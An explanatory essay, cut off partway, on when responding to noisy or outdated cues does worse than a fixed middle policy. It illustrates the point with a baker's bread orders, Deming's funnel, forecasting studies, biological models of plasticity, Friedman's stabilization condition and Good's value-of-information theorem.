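# When adapting to a changing environment does worse than averaging over it

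## What does it mean to adapt to a changing world or to average over it?

An agent in a changing environment can adapt, by changing what it does in response to evidence about current conditions. Or it can average, by keeping to one fixed course of action somewhere between the best actions for the different conditions. Biologists, psychologists, statisticians and engineers have all studied this choice. Adapting is better when the evidence is good, but it can do worse than averaging when the evidence is noisy or when conditions change faster than evidence about them arrives.

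Suppose a baker's customers want 100 loaves a day on average, and the number varies only by chance from day to day, with variance σ². If the baker makes 100 loaves every morning, the average squared gap between loaves baked and loaves wanted is σ². If the baker instead makes as many loaves as customers wanted yesterday, the average squared gap doubles to 2σ², because each gap now includes the chance variation of both days.

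The statistician W. Edwards Deming devised a physical version, the funnel experiment, which the Deming Institute describes on its website. A marble drops through a funnel towards a target on a sheet of paper, and the operator may move the funnel after each drop to make up for the last miss. If the funnel starts over the target, each correction carries the last drop's error into the next one, and the variance doubles, as it does for the baker. Deming called this tampering.

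People tamper, though how much depends on the task. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) had business students order stock for a fictional product. The students knew that a computer drew demand in each round evenly from 1 to 300, so the last round's demand was no help in predicting the next. They still moved their orders towards it in 24.7% of decisions. They moved away from it in 11.0% and repeated the previous order in the other 64.3%. Schweitzer and Cachon judged the effect small.

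Forecasting experiments show a stronger pull. The usual measure there is the learning rate, α, the fraction of each error by which a forecaster moves the next forecast:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (observed value − old forecast)

At α = 0 the forecast never moves, and at α = 1 it equals the latest observation. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, estimated α for people forecasting a series of demand figures. When the underlying level of demand never shifted, the best α was 0, but the forecasters used 0.39. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in their *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated the experiment at two universities and got 0.37 and 0.29. A forecaster who applied the rule at α = 0.39 to a steady series would have a mean squared error about 24% higher than someone who used the long-run average.

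Where demand shifted a great deal, forecasters reacted too little rather than too much. The best α was 0.94, but the original forecasters used 0.70 and both replication groups used 0.79. Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* offers a plausible explanation for both errors. People attend first to the signal in front of them and only second to the system that produced it, so their reactions vary too little between environments. Kremer and colleagues found that this hurt forecasters' performance more in stable environments than in unstable ones.

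### Agents, states and cues

In *Adaptive plasticity*, a chapter on the value of cognition, Godfrey-Smith (1996) asked when an organism should use imperfect information about its surroundings and when it should ignore that information and always choose the same option.

An agent is anything that turns what it has observed into an action. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from a history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. This function is the agent's policy. The state is the condition of the environment that determines which action is best, and the agent usually cannot observe it directly. Instead, the agent receives cues, which are any observations, rewards or feedback that may bear on the state. Because a cue can be useless or misleading, *Adaptive explanations for sensitive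 windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) distinguishes cues from information, which by definition reduces uncertainty.

Plasticity is the capacity to change behaviour in response to cues. Abel and colleagues measure it as the information that flows from an agent's observations into its later actions. An agent that always takes the same action or follows a timetable has none. The measure doesn't depend on whether the agent benefits from responding to what it observes, so an agent that copies a stream of coin flips scores as high as its set of actions allows. Biologists often use a simpler measure. Del Giudice (2015), in *Plasticity as a developing trait*, treats plasticity as a slope, the amount an organism's response changes for each unit of change in the cue, so a fixed policy has a slope of zero.

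### Two states and four agents

The simplest model in which either answer to Godfrey-Smith's question can be right has two states. In one the best action is +d, in the other −d. The penalty is squared loss: if the best action is x, taking action a costs (a − x)², so a miss twice as large costs four times as much. (Other penalties can change which policy wins.)

In Markov switching, the state switches at each step with probability s, regardless of earlier steps. Over time the two states are equally common, and each visit to a state lasts 1/s steps on average. Successive states agree with probability 1 − s and differ with probability s. The correlation between successive states, called the persistence, is the difference between these probabilities, ρ = 1 − 2s. At s = 0.01, a state lasts about 100 steps and ρ is 0.98. At s = 0.5, ρ is 0 and past states don't help predict the present one. *An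 evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) uses the same relation, written in terms of the probability that a state persists.

The problem arises only when the switching is unpredictable. The phases of the moon also change, as O'Reilly (2013) points out in *Making predictions in a changing world*, but anyone can compute them in advance, so there is nothing new to learn.

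The agent observes y = x + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The model therefore depends on three quantities: d², which measures how much the state matters; σ², which measures how noisy the agent's observations are; and s, which determines how quickly old evidence goes out of date. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms in embodied agents* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) simulates a closely related problem. Its agents predict the value of food while the values of the food's ingredients switch between two sets with a fixed probability per step. The feedback is noisy, the penalty is squared error, and each agent starts at the average of the two sets.

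Four agents show the range of possibilities. The first knows the state, always takes the best action and loses nothing. No real agent can do this, but it gives a lower bound on the loss. The second follows the middle policy, taking action 0 at every step, and loses d² in either state. The third trusts its evidence fully, so it takes action y and loses σ² on average, because all its error is noise.

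The fourth agent weighs its evidence correctly, which under squared loss means acting on the average value of x given what it has seen. In the simplest version, it multiplies the latest reading by a constant w. The best constant is w = d²/(d² + σ²), which is close to 1 when the reading is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. The loss is then d²σ²/(d² + σ²), which is always less than both d² and σ². In Del Giudice's terms, w is the slope of the response, which is 0 for the middle policy, 1 for full trust, and in between for this agent.

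Let the baker's true demand now alternate between 110 and 90 loaves, so that d = 10 and action 0 stands for baking 100.

| Agent | Average loss | Noise σ = 5 | Noise σ = 10 | Noise σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds the middle policy | d² | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trusts its evidence fully | σ² | 25 | 100 | 225 |
| Weighs its evidence by w | d²σ²/(d² + σ²) | 20 | 50 | 69 |

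These losses measure the distance from the best action for the state, so they exclude the random daily variation that a baker can't plan for. Full trust beats the middle policy only when σ is below d. For a cue with only two values, the two policies break even at a reliability of three-quarters. An agent that also uses the fact that only two states exist can do better than one that uses the constant w, and at σ = 5 it would lose about 7 instead of 20.

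If the baker must instead act on yesterday's reading, the state has since switched with probability s, and a switch moves the best action by 2d. Fully trusting the reading then gives an expected loss of σ² + 4sd². With σ = 5 and s = 0.2 that is 105, slightly worse than ignoring the reading. Even a noiseless reading, fully trusted, loses to the middle policy once s exceeds one-quarter. An agent that scales the same stale reading correctly still loses only about 71, so the third agent does worse than the middle policy because it gives the reading too much weight.

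### What "robust" means

"Robust" here means only that a policy performs tolerably in every state, with no attempt to find out which state holds. Control engineers make a similar distinction. An adaptive controller re-estimates the system it is steering, such as an aircraft that grows lighter as it burns fuel, and adjusts its rules. A robust controller keeps one set of rules that works as long as the system stays within known bounds. The middle policy needs such knowledge too, because choosing a point halfway between two states requires knowing roughly where they are.

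In the two-state model, the middle policy is the most robust fixed action by both usual standards, average loss and worst-case loss. A fixed action a has a loss of (a − d)² in one state and (a + d)² in the other. The average of the two is a² + d², and the larger is (|a| + d)². Both are smallest at a = 0, the middle policy, where they equal d².

That agreement depends on the symmetry. If the +d state held 80% of the time, the fixed action with the best average would be 0.6d. It would lose 0.64d² on average but 2.56d² in the rarer state. Someone who cared most about the worst case would stay at 0 and lose d² in either state.

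Averaging is easy to confuse with two other ways of ignoring cues: committing to one extreme and picking an extreme at random. The "information ignorer" in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) commits to one extreme. It is a prey animal, such as a jellyfish, that cannot detect predators and always swims briskly, which keeps it safe when a predator is near but wastes energy when none is. Picking an extreme at random is the individual's version of diversified bet-hedging, in which a lineage produces a spread of different types. *Adaptation to fluctuating environments in a selection experiment with Drosophila melanogaster* distinguishes that spread from the compromise generalist, a single type that does reasonably well everywhere. The generalist is the biological counterpart of the middle policy. In the two-state model,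 always playing +d and tossing a coin between +d and −d both lose 2d² on average, twice what the middle policy loses.

### Three processes called adaptation

The word "adapt" also covers processes that run on very different timescales. An animal may respond to a cue present now. In an example from Fawcett and Frankenhuis, males of the cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni* change their behaviour within minutes when the membership of their group changes. Cues an animal met in the past may also change it lastingly, through learning or through differences in how it grows. Water fleas that detect a predator's chemicals grow a protective helmet and a tail spine, while genetically identical fleas that don't detect them grow neither. Del Giudice places such changes on a continuum from brief and reversible to permanent.

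Evolution changes a population over generations and need not change any individual. Ku and colleagues recall an experiment by the biologist Conrad Waddington, who exposed fruit fly pupae to a heat shock and bred only from those that grew wings without cross-veins. Eventually flies grew these wings without the heat shock, because selection had turned a response to a cue into a fixed trait. Ku and colleagues find a parallel in Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, where a network's use of examples in its prompt resembles plasticity and the slow change of its weights in training resembles evolution.

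In the two-state model, these processes act on different quantities. Responding to a present cue means multiplying the current reading by some w, and how well this works depends only on d² and σ². Learning means carrying an estimate from step to step and updating it at rate α, so how well it works also depends on the switching rate s. As O'Reilly shows, an estimate based on a few recent observations fluctuates with each one, but using many observations makes the estimate slow to reflect a change. Evolution sets w and α, or the fixed action, over many lifetimes.

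A population can average over a changing environment in its genes while adapting to it in its behaviour. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) describes this in simulated populations whose environment changed cyclically. When change outpaced selection, the population of learners evolved an intermediate inherited aptitude. Learning fitted their behaviour to current conditions, and selection made that learning more efficient. If cues are poor enough, selection can also favour individuals that do not respond at all. Such a population is averaging in the sense used here, although a biologist would rightly say that it had adapted.

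## How reliable must a cue be before it is worth following?

Suppose the baker's customers want 110 loaves on busy days and 90 on slow days, and each morning a neighbour who can see the railway station tells the baker which kind of day it will be. This tip is a cue with two values, and its reliability, r, is the probability that it is correct. The tip is no better than a coin toss at r = 0.5 and always correct at r = 1. Busy and slow days are equally common, and the baker gets one tip and makes one decision.

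If the baker trusts the tip fully, baking 110 loaves or 90 as the neighbour suggests, the loss is zero when the tip is right. When it is wrong, the baker misses by the distance between the states, 2d, for a squared loss of 4d². Tips are wrong with probability 1 − r, so the average loss under full trust is 4(1 − r)d². The middle policy, 100 loaves every day, has a loss of d² whatever the neighbour says. Full trust therefore does better only when r exceeds 3/4, meaning that fewer than one tip in four is wrong.

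Between 1/2 and 3/4 the tip is informative, yet a baker who obeys it does worse than one who ignores it. The trouble is the size of the response. After a "busy" tip the best action is x = +d with probability r and x = −d with probability 1 − r, and the average of these is (2r − 1)d. Under squared loss that average is the best response. It misses by 2(1 − r)d when the tip is right and by 2rd when the tip is wrong, so its expected loss is

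r × 4(1 − r)²d² + (1 − r) × 4r²d² = 4r(1 − r)d²

This is below d² at every reliability except 1/2, where the two are equal. For the baker, with d = 10, the figures are:

| Reliability r | Loss with full trust | Loss with the middle policy | Best change from 100 loaves | Loss with the best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 100 | 2 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 75 |
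| 0.9 | 40 | 100 | 8 | 36 |

At r = 0.9, the baker gains little by shrinking the response, because trusting the tip fully already gets most of the benefit. At r = 0.6, the best shrunken response cuts the loss by only 4% compared with ignoring the tip, while following the tip fully increases the loss by 60%.

The baker doesn't need to get the shrinkage exactly right, because any change smaller than twice the best one still beats the middle policy. At r = 0.6, the baker gains by moving fewer than 4 loaves and loses by moving more than 4. But a baker who thinks a 60% tip is 70% reliable will move 4 loaves and gain nothing, and one who thinks it is 80% reliable will move 6 and do worse than with no tip. In general, overrating a cue's margin over chance by a factor of two removes all the benefit of following it.

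### The covariance rule

The 3/4 threshold is one case of a rule that holds for any cue and any response under squared loss. Measure everything from the middle policy, so that the best action x and the response a both average zero. The expected loss from responding is then

E(x − a)² = Var(x) + Var(a) − 2Cov(x, a)

The middle policy loses Var(x). Responding is better only if the other two terms sum to less than zero, which means

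Cov(x, a) > ½Var(a)

Following a cue is worthwhile only if the covariance between the response and its target exceeds half the response's variance. So when the agent moves by one unit, the best action must on average have moved the same way by more than half a unit. The more the response varies, the higher this covariance must be, and a response unrelated to the target does harm in proportion to its variance.

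With the neighbour's tip, a fully trusting response has variance d² and covariance (2r − 1)d² with the target, and the rule gives r > 3/4 again. It also yields the limits already met for noisy readings (σ below d) and for noiseless readings one step old (s below one-quarter). (If the response doesn't average zero, the square of its average is a further loss, which makes the condition stricter.)

### Friedman's condition for steadying an economy

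Economists know this inequality from an argument about government policy. The economist Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*, asked when a government that tries to smooth out booms and slumps will succeed. Let X be the movement of national income around its trend without the policy, and let Y be the movement that the policy causes. Income then varies as X + Y, with variance

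Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y)

The policy steadies the economy only if this is less than Var(X), so the covariance must be negative and larger in size than half of Var(Y). The covariance must be negative here and positive in the baker's case only because the government wants to cancel a movement rather than match it.

Friedman's version uses correlation, which separates the timing of a policy from its size. A policy stabilizes income only if the correlation between income without the policy (X) and the policy's effects (Y) is below −½ × (standard deviation of Y ÷ standard deviation of X). Suppose income without the policy has a standard deviation of 2% around its trend. A policy whose effects have a standard deviation of 1% needs a correlation below −0.25, and one whose effects have a standard deviation of 2% needs a correlation below −0.5. At 4%, the correlation would have to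 be below −1, which is impossible, so no timing could make the policy helpful. If the policy's effects are as large as the original fluctuations but uncorrelated with them, the policy doubles the variance, as the operator of Deming's funnel does by correcting for chance.

So it isn't enough for policy to push in the right direction more often than the wrong one. If the economy had two equally likely states and the government always pushed at full strength, it would have to be right more than three times in four. Friedman thought this unlikely because monetary policy takes effect after long and variable delays, so a stimulus meant for a slump may arrive during the recovery. He came to prefer fixed long-run rules to discretion, which the Future of Freedom Foundation traces to the economist Henry Simons.

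The inequality is an identity about variances, so it doesn't measure how well timed any actual policy is. Nor does it rule out intervening. With any negative correlation, a small enough policy will reduce the variance, and a policy of the best size multiplies the variance by one minus the squared correlation. The argument is therefore stronger against large interventions than against cautious ones. But a government has to know the correlation to choose the right size, and if it overrates its own timing, as the baker overrates the neighbour, it will intervene too strongly.

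### Choices with no middle

Sometimes the agent can't compromise without a large loss, unlike in the cases so far. In the evolutionary model of *Geometry of environment-to-phenotype mapping* (2018), organisms with a noisy cue evolve to ignore it and express one constant phenotype when selection is weak. When selection is strong, the average phenotype does badly in every environment, so the organisms express one extreme or another according to the cue. Because the cue is nearly random, the population spreads over the different types.

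Many decisions, such as whether to flee, have no middle option. Godfrey-Smith built his basic model for these decisions. It has two states of the environment and two options, each right in a different state. An organism can follow a cue or always choose the same option, and following the cue has no disadvantage except the wrong decisions it leads to. The states may differ in how common they are and how much they matter.

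Call the option that is better on average the default, and the other the exception. The result then needs five quantities:

- π is the probability of the state in which the exception is right.
- g is what the organism gains by making the exception in that state.
- l is what it loses by making the exception in the other state.
- h is the probability that a flexible organism makes the exception when it is right.
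- f is the probability that it makes the exception when it is wrong.

Compared with always taking the default, flexibility gains hπg and loses f(1 − π)l. It wins when

h/f > (1 − π)l / (πg)

The left side measures how well the organism tells the states apart. The right side, K, measures how much better the default is than the exception for an organism with no cue, so K is at least 1. If the cue is equally reliable in both states, h = r and f = 1 − r, and the condition becomes r > K/(1 + K).

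With equal stakes and equally common states, K is 1 and any cue better than chance is worth following. This threshold is lower than 3/4 because the flexible organism is being compared with a fixed extreme instead of a middle policy. The threshold rises quickly when one state is more common than the other. If the default is right 80% of the time, the cue must be more than 80% reliable. If a wrong exception to the default also loses five times what a right one gains, the cue must be more than 95% reliable.

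Sober (1994), in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, describes an organism that meets a tiger. It can judge the danger by whether the tiger wags its tail, or it can believe that all tigers are dangerous whatever it sees. Suppose half of all tigers are dangerous, and trusting a dangerous one is 50 times as harmful to the organism as running from a harmless one. The organism should then stick to its prejudice unless the tail cue is accurate more than 98% of the time.

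According to Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Godfrey-Smith set two conditions for cognition to be useful. The states that matter to the organism must vary, and their link to what the organism can observe must be stable. Both conditions appear in the inequality. If the state hardly ever varies, π is close to zero and K becomes very large. If the link between cue and state is unstable, h/f falls towards 1.

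### Accurate cues that are not worth following

A cue can be right at least nine times in ten and still not be worth following. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, compares two ways of detecting a predator. The first misses 10% of predators and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions. The second misses 5% and raises a false alarm on 10%. An animal scores 1 for a correct decision, 0.5 for fleeing when there is no predator and 0.1 for staying when there is one. If predators are present half the time, the second detector does better, with an average score of 0.953 against 0.943. If they are present 1% of the time, the first does better, with 0.974 against 0.950.

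Autzen uses the example to assess a claim by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny held that, where a detector drives one specific behaviour, selection can favour the detector that makes more errors if those errors do little harm. Autzen finds that the harm done by errors determines which detector is favoured only if the states are equally common. Otherwise, the frequencies of the states matter too. With the same payoffs, an animal is better off without a detector when predators are present 1% of the time. Never fleeing then scores 0.991, which beats both detectors, and even the better detector's h/f of 18 is below K, which is 55. When predators are present half the time, either detector does far better than the best fixed policy, which is always to flee and scores 0.75.

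An alarm can also be worth following when it is usually false. With the detector that raises fewer false alarms, fleeing on the alarm starts to beat never fleeing once predators are present about 3% of the time. At that point nearly two-thirds of alarms are false, but following them is still worthwhile because missing a predator does more harm than fleeing unnecessarily. So whether a cue is good enough can't be judged from a single accuracy figure. Godfrey-Smith, as Autzen explains, treats reliability as two separate error rates and offers no formula for combining them. How to weigh the two depends on the stakes and on how often each state occurs.

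The flexible organism must also beat the better of the two fixed options, and comparing it with the worse one can completely change the result. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, imagine a frog that sees flies and small pellets. A "safe" frog eats both, and a "risky" frog tries to tell them apart and sometimes fails. In their example, pellets are five times as common as flies, and a frog gains 2 by eating a fly and loses 80 by eating a pellet. The risky frog does better than the safe one as long as it mistakes each for the other fewer than 200 times in 201. Such poor discrimination is enough only because the safe frog follows the worse of the two fixed policies. A frog that ate neither would lose nothing, and to beat it the risky frog would have to be right more than 200 times in 201. Roche and Sober acknowledge that a different fixed behaviour would give a different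 criterion. The comparison with the safe frog is enough for their aim, which is to show that selection can favour a strategy that produces false beliefs.

A cue below the reliability threshold is best ignored. *The fitness value of information* gives the corresponding result for the growth of a lineage. If organisms would commit to one option without a signal, and no signal is strong enough to change that decision, the signal adds nothing to growth. It doesn't reduce growth either, consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt an agent that uses it optimally. Losses occur when organisms act on a cue that should have left their decision unchanged.

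### Heiner's reliability condition

The economist Ronald Heiner used the same inequality in 1983 to explain why people follow rules. He called it the reliability condition. An agent should add an action to its repertoire only if

h/f > (l/g) × (1 − π)/π

where h is the chance that the agent selects the action when it is right, f the chance that it selects the action when it is wrong, g the gain in the first case, l the loss in the second, and π the probability that circumstances are right for the action. (Heiner's own letters for h and f were r and w.) As a summary of his article, Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, puts it in words, the expected gain from choosing the action at the right time must exceed the expected loss from choosing it at the wrong time.

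Suppose an action gains as much on the right occasion as it loses on the wrong one, and an agent recognises the right occasion 90% of the time. If the right occasion comes one day in five, the agent benefits from having the action available as long as it misuses the action on fewer than 22.5% of the other days. If the right occasion comes one day in a hundred, the limit is 0.9%. So an agent that makes mistakes should confine itself to actions that suit fairly common situations, even though some others would help in rare ones.

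Heiner concludes that behaviour becomes more regular as uncertainty grows, which reverses the common assumption in economics that behaviour is predictable because people optimise. An agent with perfect information and unlimited skill would respond to every small change in its surroundings, so an observer would find its behaviour very hard to predict. Uncertainty lowers h/f, so fewer actions pass the test and the agent falls back on a small set of rules. Living Economics lists behaviour that fits this account but is anomalous under standard theory, such as businesses' slow response to infrequent shocks.

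The argument holds for agents that can only adopt an action or give it up, and can't improve how they use it. Many agents can instead keep a rarely useful action and demand stronger evidence before taking it, which usually lowers f more than h. Their behaviour is then predictable most of the time, but not fixed. For example, a firm might never change its prices in response to one bad week, but still change them after a collapse in sales.

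### Choosing how readily to respond

In Godfrey-Smith's basic model, the organism cannot change how reliable the cue is. His second model, in the next chapter, *The signal detection model* (1996), lets the organism influence that reliability and includes drawbacks to being flexible. The mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint stimulus is present.

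The cue now varies in strength, like a rustle in the grass. It tends to be stronger when a predator is near, but the two ranges overlap. The organism sets a threshold and flees when the cue exceeds it. A low threshold catches nearly every predator but causes many false alarms, while a high one causes few false alarms but misses many predators. The organism does best if it makes the exception only when the cue it receives is more than K times as likely in the state where the exception is right as in the other state.

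Turner and colleagues use a model of this kind, in which the jellyfish always swims briskly if it can't detect predators. Staying calm is therefore the exception, and an error means missing a predator. They assume that cue strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a predator raises the mean by y, which measures how good the sensor is. They define the complexity of the environment, γ, as the amount at stake in avoiding needless flight divided by the amount at stake in avoiding predators, so γ = 1/K.

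At γ = 0.43, one of the values they examine, and with a sensor of y = 1, a jellyfish that puts its threshold halfway between the two means is right 69% of the time in either state. It would need to be right 70% of the time to match a jellyfish that always flees, so it does slightly worse. If it lowers the threshold to the best position, it misses only 9% of predators but flees on 63% of safe occasions. When predators are present a quarter of the time, it is then wrong about half the time, compared with 31% for the halfway threshold. It still does better than it would with the halfway threshold or by always fleeing, because it misses fewer predators, and missing a predator does more harm than fleeing unnecessarily.

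With normally distributed cues, some cue is always strong enough to justify an exception, however poor the sensor. An organism with a well-placed threshold and no penalty for having a sensor can therefore always do at least slightly better than one that ignores the cue. In the model, ignoring the cue can be better only if the threshold is badly placed or the sensor's penalty exceeds its benefit. Turner and colleagues include a penalty for every unit of y. At one of the penalty levels they use, equal to a tenth of the stake in avoiding predators, the jellyfish needs a sensor of about y = 2 for the cue to be worth following if its threshold is halfway, and about 1.5 if the threshold is in the best position.

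### When reliability itself evolves

These thresholds assume that a cue's reliability depends only on the environment, but it also depends on the animal's sense organs and nervous system, which evolve. An animal's cues may be too poor to follow only because its senses haven't had time to improve. Turner and colleagues point out that most earlier models held reliability fixed, even though animals devote substantial resources to better sensing. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy.

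Turner and colleagues' 2024 model lets the sensor and the threshold evolve together. Investment in the sensor depends on the combined harm of the two kinds of error, because a better sensor reduces both. The bias of the threshold depends on how much more harmful one error is than the other. An animal that faces one very harmful error may therefore evolve both a good sensor and a tendency to partly disregard it. Turner and colleagues suggest this may explain mosquitoes that specialise in biting humans, which can detect human odour reliably and also have a strong tendency to attack whenever they smell it.

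The reliability threshold remains even when reliability can evolve, because selection can improve a sensor only while the animals that use it survive. New sensors are likely to be poor, and a mutation may pair them with a response threshold in the wrong place. In the model, mutants whose errors do too much harm die out before their sensors can improve, and the population goes on ignoring the cue. A poor sensor can still spread if its bias is suitable, but a bias in the wrong direction, such as staying calm too often among deadly predators, can stop even a fairly good one from spreading.

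This makes the outcome depend on history. In one example, Turner and colleagues begin with γ = 0.86, where needless flight matters nearly as much as predators do, and cue users spread. Predators then become deadlier and γ falls to 0.43. Populations whose sensors and thresholds already control errors well enough evolve better sensors, since errors now do more harm in total. In populations at an earlier stage, animals that ignore the cue take over. The model is simplified, with a single task and no learning within a lifetime, and Turner and colleagues don't test it against data on how any particular sense evolved. If it is right, one species could use a cue that another in the same environment ignores, because only the first had already evolved a good enough sensor when the danger increased.

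## If free information cannot hurt, how can adapting hurt?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who can look at a cue for free before choosing should never expect to do worse by looking, provided the agent responds to the cue in the best possible way. The baker loses more by obeying a 60% reliable tip than by ignoring it, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because obeying a weak tip in full isn't the best response.

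Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot. If both calculations are correct, it isn't obvious why a bettor should use the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds similar arguments in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

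### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent will see one of several cues. Let p(k) be the probability of seeing cue k, and V(a | k) the expected payoff of action a once the agent has seen it. An agent that chooses without looking must take one action whatever the cue would have been, so the best it can expect is

maxₐ Σₖ p(k) V(a | k)

An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each cue, and expects

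Σₖ p(k) maxₐ V(a | k)

The expected payoff from looking at the cue before acting is never lower than the expected payoff from acting without looking. If a₀ is the best action without looking, it is still available after any cue, so the best action after that cue has an expected payoff at least as high as that of a₀. Since this holds for every cue, it also holds for the average over cues. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, sum up the proof by saying that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. The agent strictly gains unless one action is best after every cue.

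In their example, a fair coin flip determines which of two urns a marble is drawn from. One urn holds only black marbles and the other only white. A bettor wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Betting without knowing the urn gains 1 on average. If the bettor first learns which urn it is and bets only when it is the black one, the average rises to 1.5.

Half the time the bettor hears bad news, and the value of the bettor's position falls from 1 to 0. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2017) suggests that when most news is bad, an animal that relies on rules of thumb may not benefit from gathering information, even for free. But the paper's measure counts bad news as a loss even when it prevents a bigger one, as it does when the bettor hears about the white urn and avoids losing 1.

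The theorem also holds when the evidence is noisy, so long as the agent allows for the noise. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to agents that are unsure what they have observed and update by Richard Jeffrey's rule. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to evidence given as likelihood ratios.

For looking never to hurt in practice, six conditions must hold:

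- The information is free, and learning it doesn't change what any outcome is worth.
- The agent knows how reliable the cue is.
- After seeing the cue, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and every action it had before is still open to it.
- Nobody else behaves differently because the agent has looked.
- The agent's probabilities are precise numbers.
- The agent can tell what evidence it has received.

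### Overrating a cue

The second condition matters most for adapting to a noisy world. Suppose a cue has reliability r, but the agent believes its reliability is r′. The agent will respond with (2r′ − 1)d, which would be the best response if the belief were true. Write m = 2r − 1 for the cue's true margin over chance and b = 2r′ − 1 for the margin the agent believes in. The response has variance b²d² and covariance bmd² with the best action, so the expected loss is

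d²(1 + b² − 2bm)

This is below d² only if b < 2m, the same factor-of-two limit as before. The expression can also be written as

d² − m²d² + (b − m)²d²

The middle term is how much the cue reduces the loss for an agent that uses it properly, and the last is how much misjudging the cue adds to the loss. With r = 0.6 and r′ = 0.9, the cue removes 0.04d² and the misjudgement adds 0.36d², for a total loss of 1.32d².

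The table shows the baker's losses when the tip is really 60% reliable and d = 10.

| Reliability the baker believes in | Change from 100 loaves | Loss the baker expects | Loss the baker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 84 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 64 | 112 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 36 | 132 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 160 |

The third column never rises above 100, as the theorem requires. But the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities to calculate what the agent should expect, and those probabilities may be wrong. A baker who believes a tip is 90% reliable correctly deduces from that belief that listening will help, but does worse than before because the belief is wrong.

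Underrating a cue is much safer than overrating it. An agent that underrates an informative cue, but still thinks it better than chance, always does better than the middle policy, because its response is in the right direction, though too small. Overrating a cue can raise the loss above d² only if the cue is weak, with a true reliability below 3/4, because above that even full trust beats the middle policy.

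### An agent that distrusts its later self

An agent may know a cue's reliability exactly and still have reason to avoid it. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain it will update correctly, by conditioning its old probabilities on what it learns. Few agents are entitled to that certainty. A person might have a stroke, or be too easily swayed by a charming stranger at the racetrack. Neth shows that rationality can require an agent with such doubts to turn down free, relevant information, even if it would in fact have updated correctly.

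Even a small doubt can leave the baker better off not hearing the tip. Suppose the baker knows that the neighbour is right 60% of the time, but fears getting carried away on hearing the tip and treating it as 90% reliable. If that happens with probability q, the expected loss is 96 + 36q, because overreacting raises the loss from 96 to 132. This exceeds 100, the expected loss without the tip, once q is above one-ninth.

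The same reasoning applies to deciding what other people should hear. As Neth notes, Good found in 1974 that his argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn something before making a choice. A business partner who thinks the baker trusts the neighbour too much might reasonably intercept the tip, even though the baker would reasonably want to hear it.

Some theories of risk aversion also make agents avoid information. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes an agent that compares two lotteries and gives extra weight to their worse outcomes. At first it prefers the safer lottery, but it can find out whether a particular state holds before choosing. If the state holds, both lotteries pay nothing, and if it doesn't, the agent would switch to the riskier lottery. Finding out therefore gives the same payoffs as choosing the riskier lottery from the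 start, so the agent prefers not to find out. But the riskier lottery has the higher average payoff, about 1.17 against 0.67, so finding out makes the agent worse off only by its own cautious standard.

### Information with a price or an audience

Information that isn't free is worth having only if using it gains more than getting it loses. A 60% tip reduces a perfectly calibrated baker's squared loss by 4 units, so it isn't worth having if getting it adds the equivalent of 5. Field and Bonsall point out that if an animal gives up c to gather information and nothing it could learn would change what it should do, the information is worth −c.

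Field and Bonsall apply this to a review of animal experiments in which all but one species behaved as Bayesian theory predicts in simple environments, but not in complex ones. The reviewer's explanation was that animals find it harder, or take longer, to learn the background probabilities in a complex environment, and so don't know enough to use their cues well. Field and Bonsall suggest that gathering the information may not be worthwhile there, in which case it is rational for the animals to ignore their cues. They call for an experiment to test this.

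Information can have a drawback even when nobody charges for it. In Bradley and Steele's example, a person is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to name the murderer. Hearing the name makes the book less enjoyable, so the evidence isn't free in Good's sense.

Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. In the games studied in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), a receiver gathers some facts and then hears from a sender who has their own interests. If the facts make the receiver too sure that certain kinds of sender are absent, the sender's messages may stop conveying anything useful, and the receiver can end up worse off. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) analyses a seller who gives some information away in order to sell more. If the free part raises the seller's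 expected revenue, it must first lower the buyer's expected payoff by at least as much. The buyer may not be able to avoid this loss by ignoring the free information, because in one example the seller can show it directly to a judge. The weather and the baker's customers don't react to being predicted, so these harms don't arise there.

### When probabilities are imprecise

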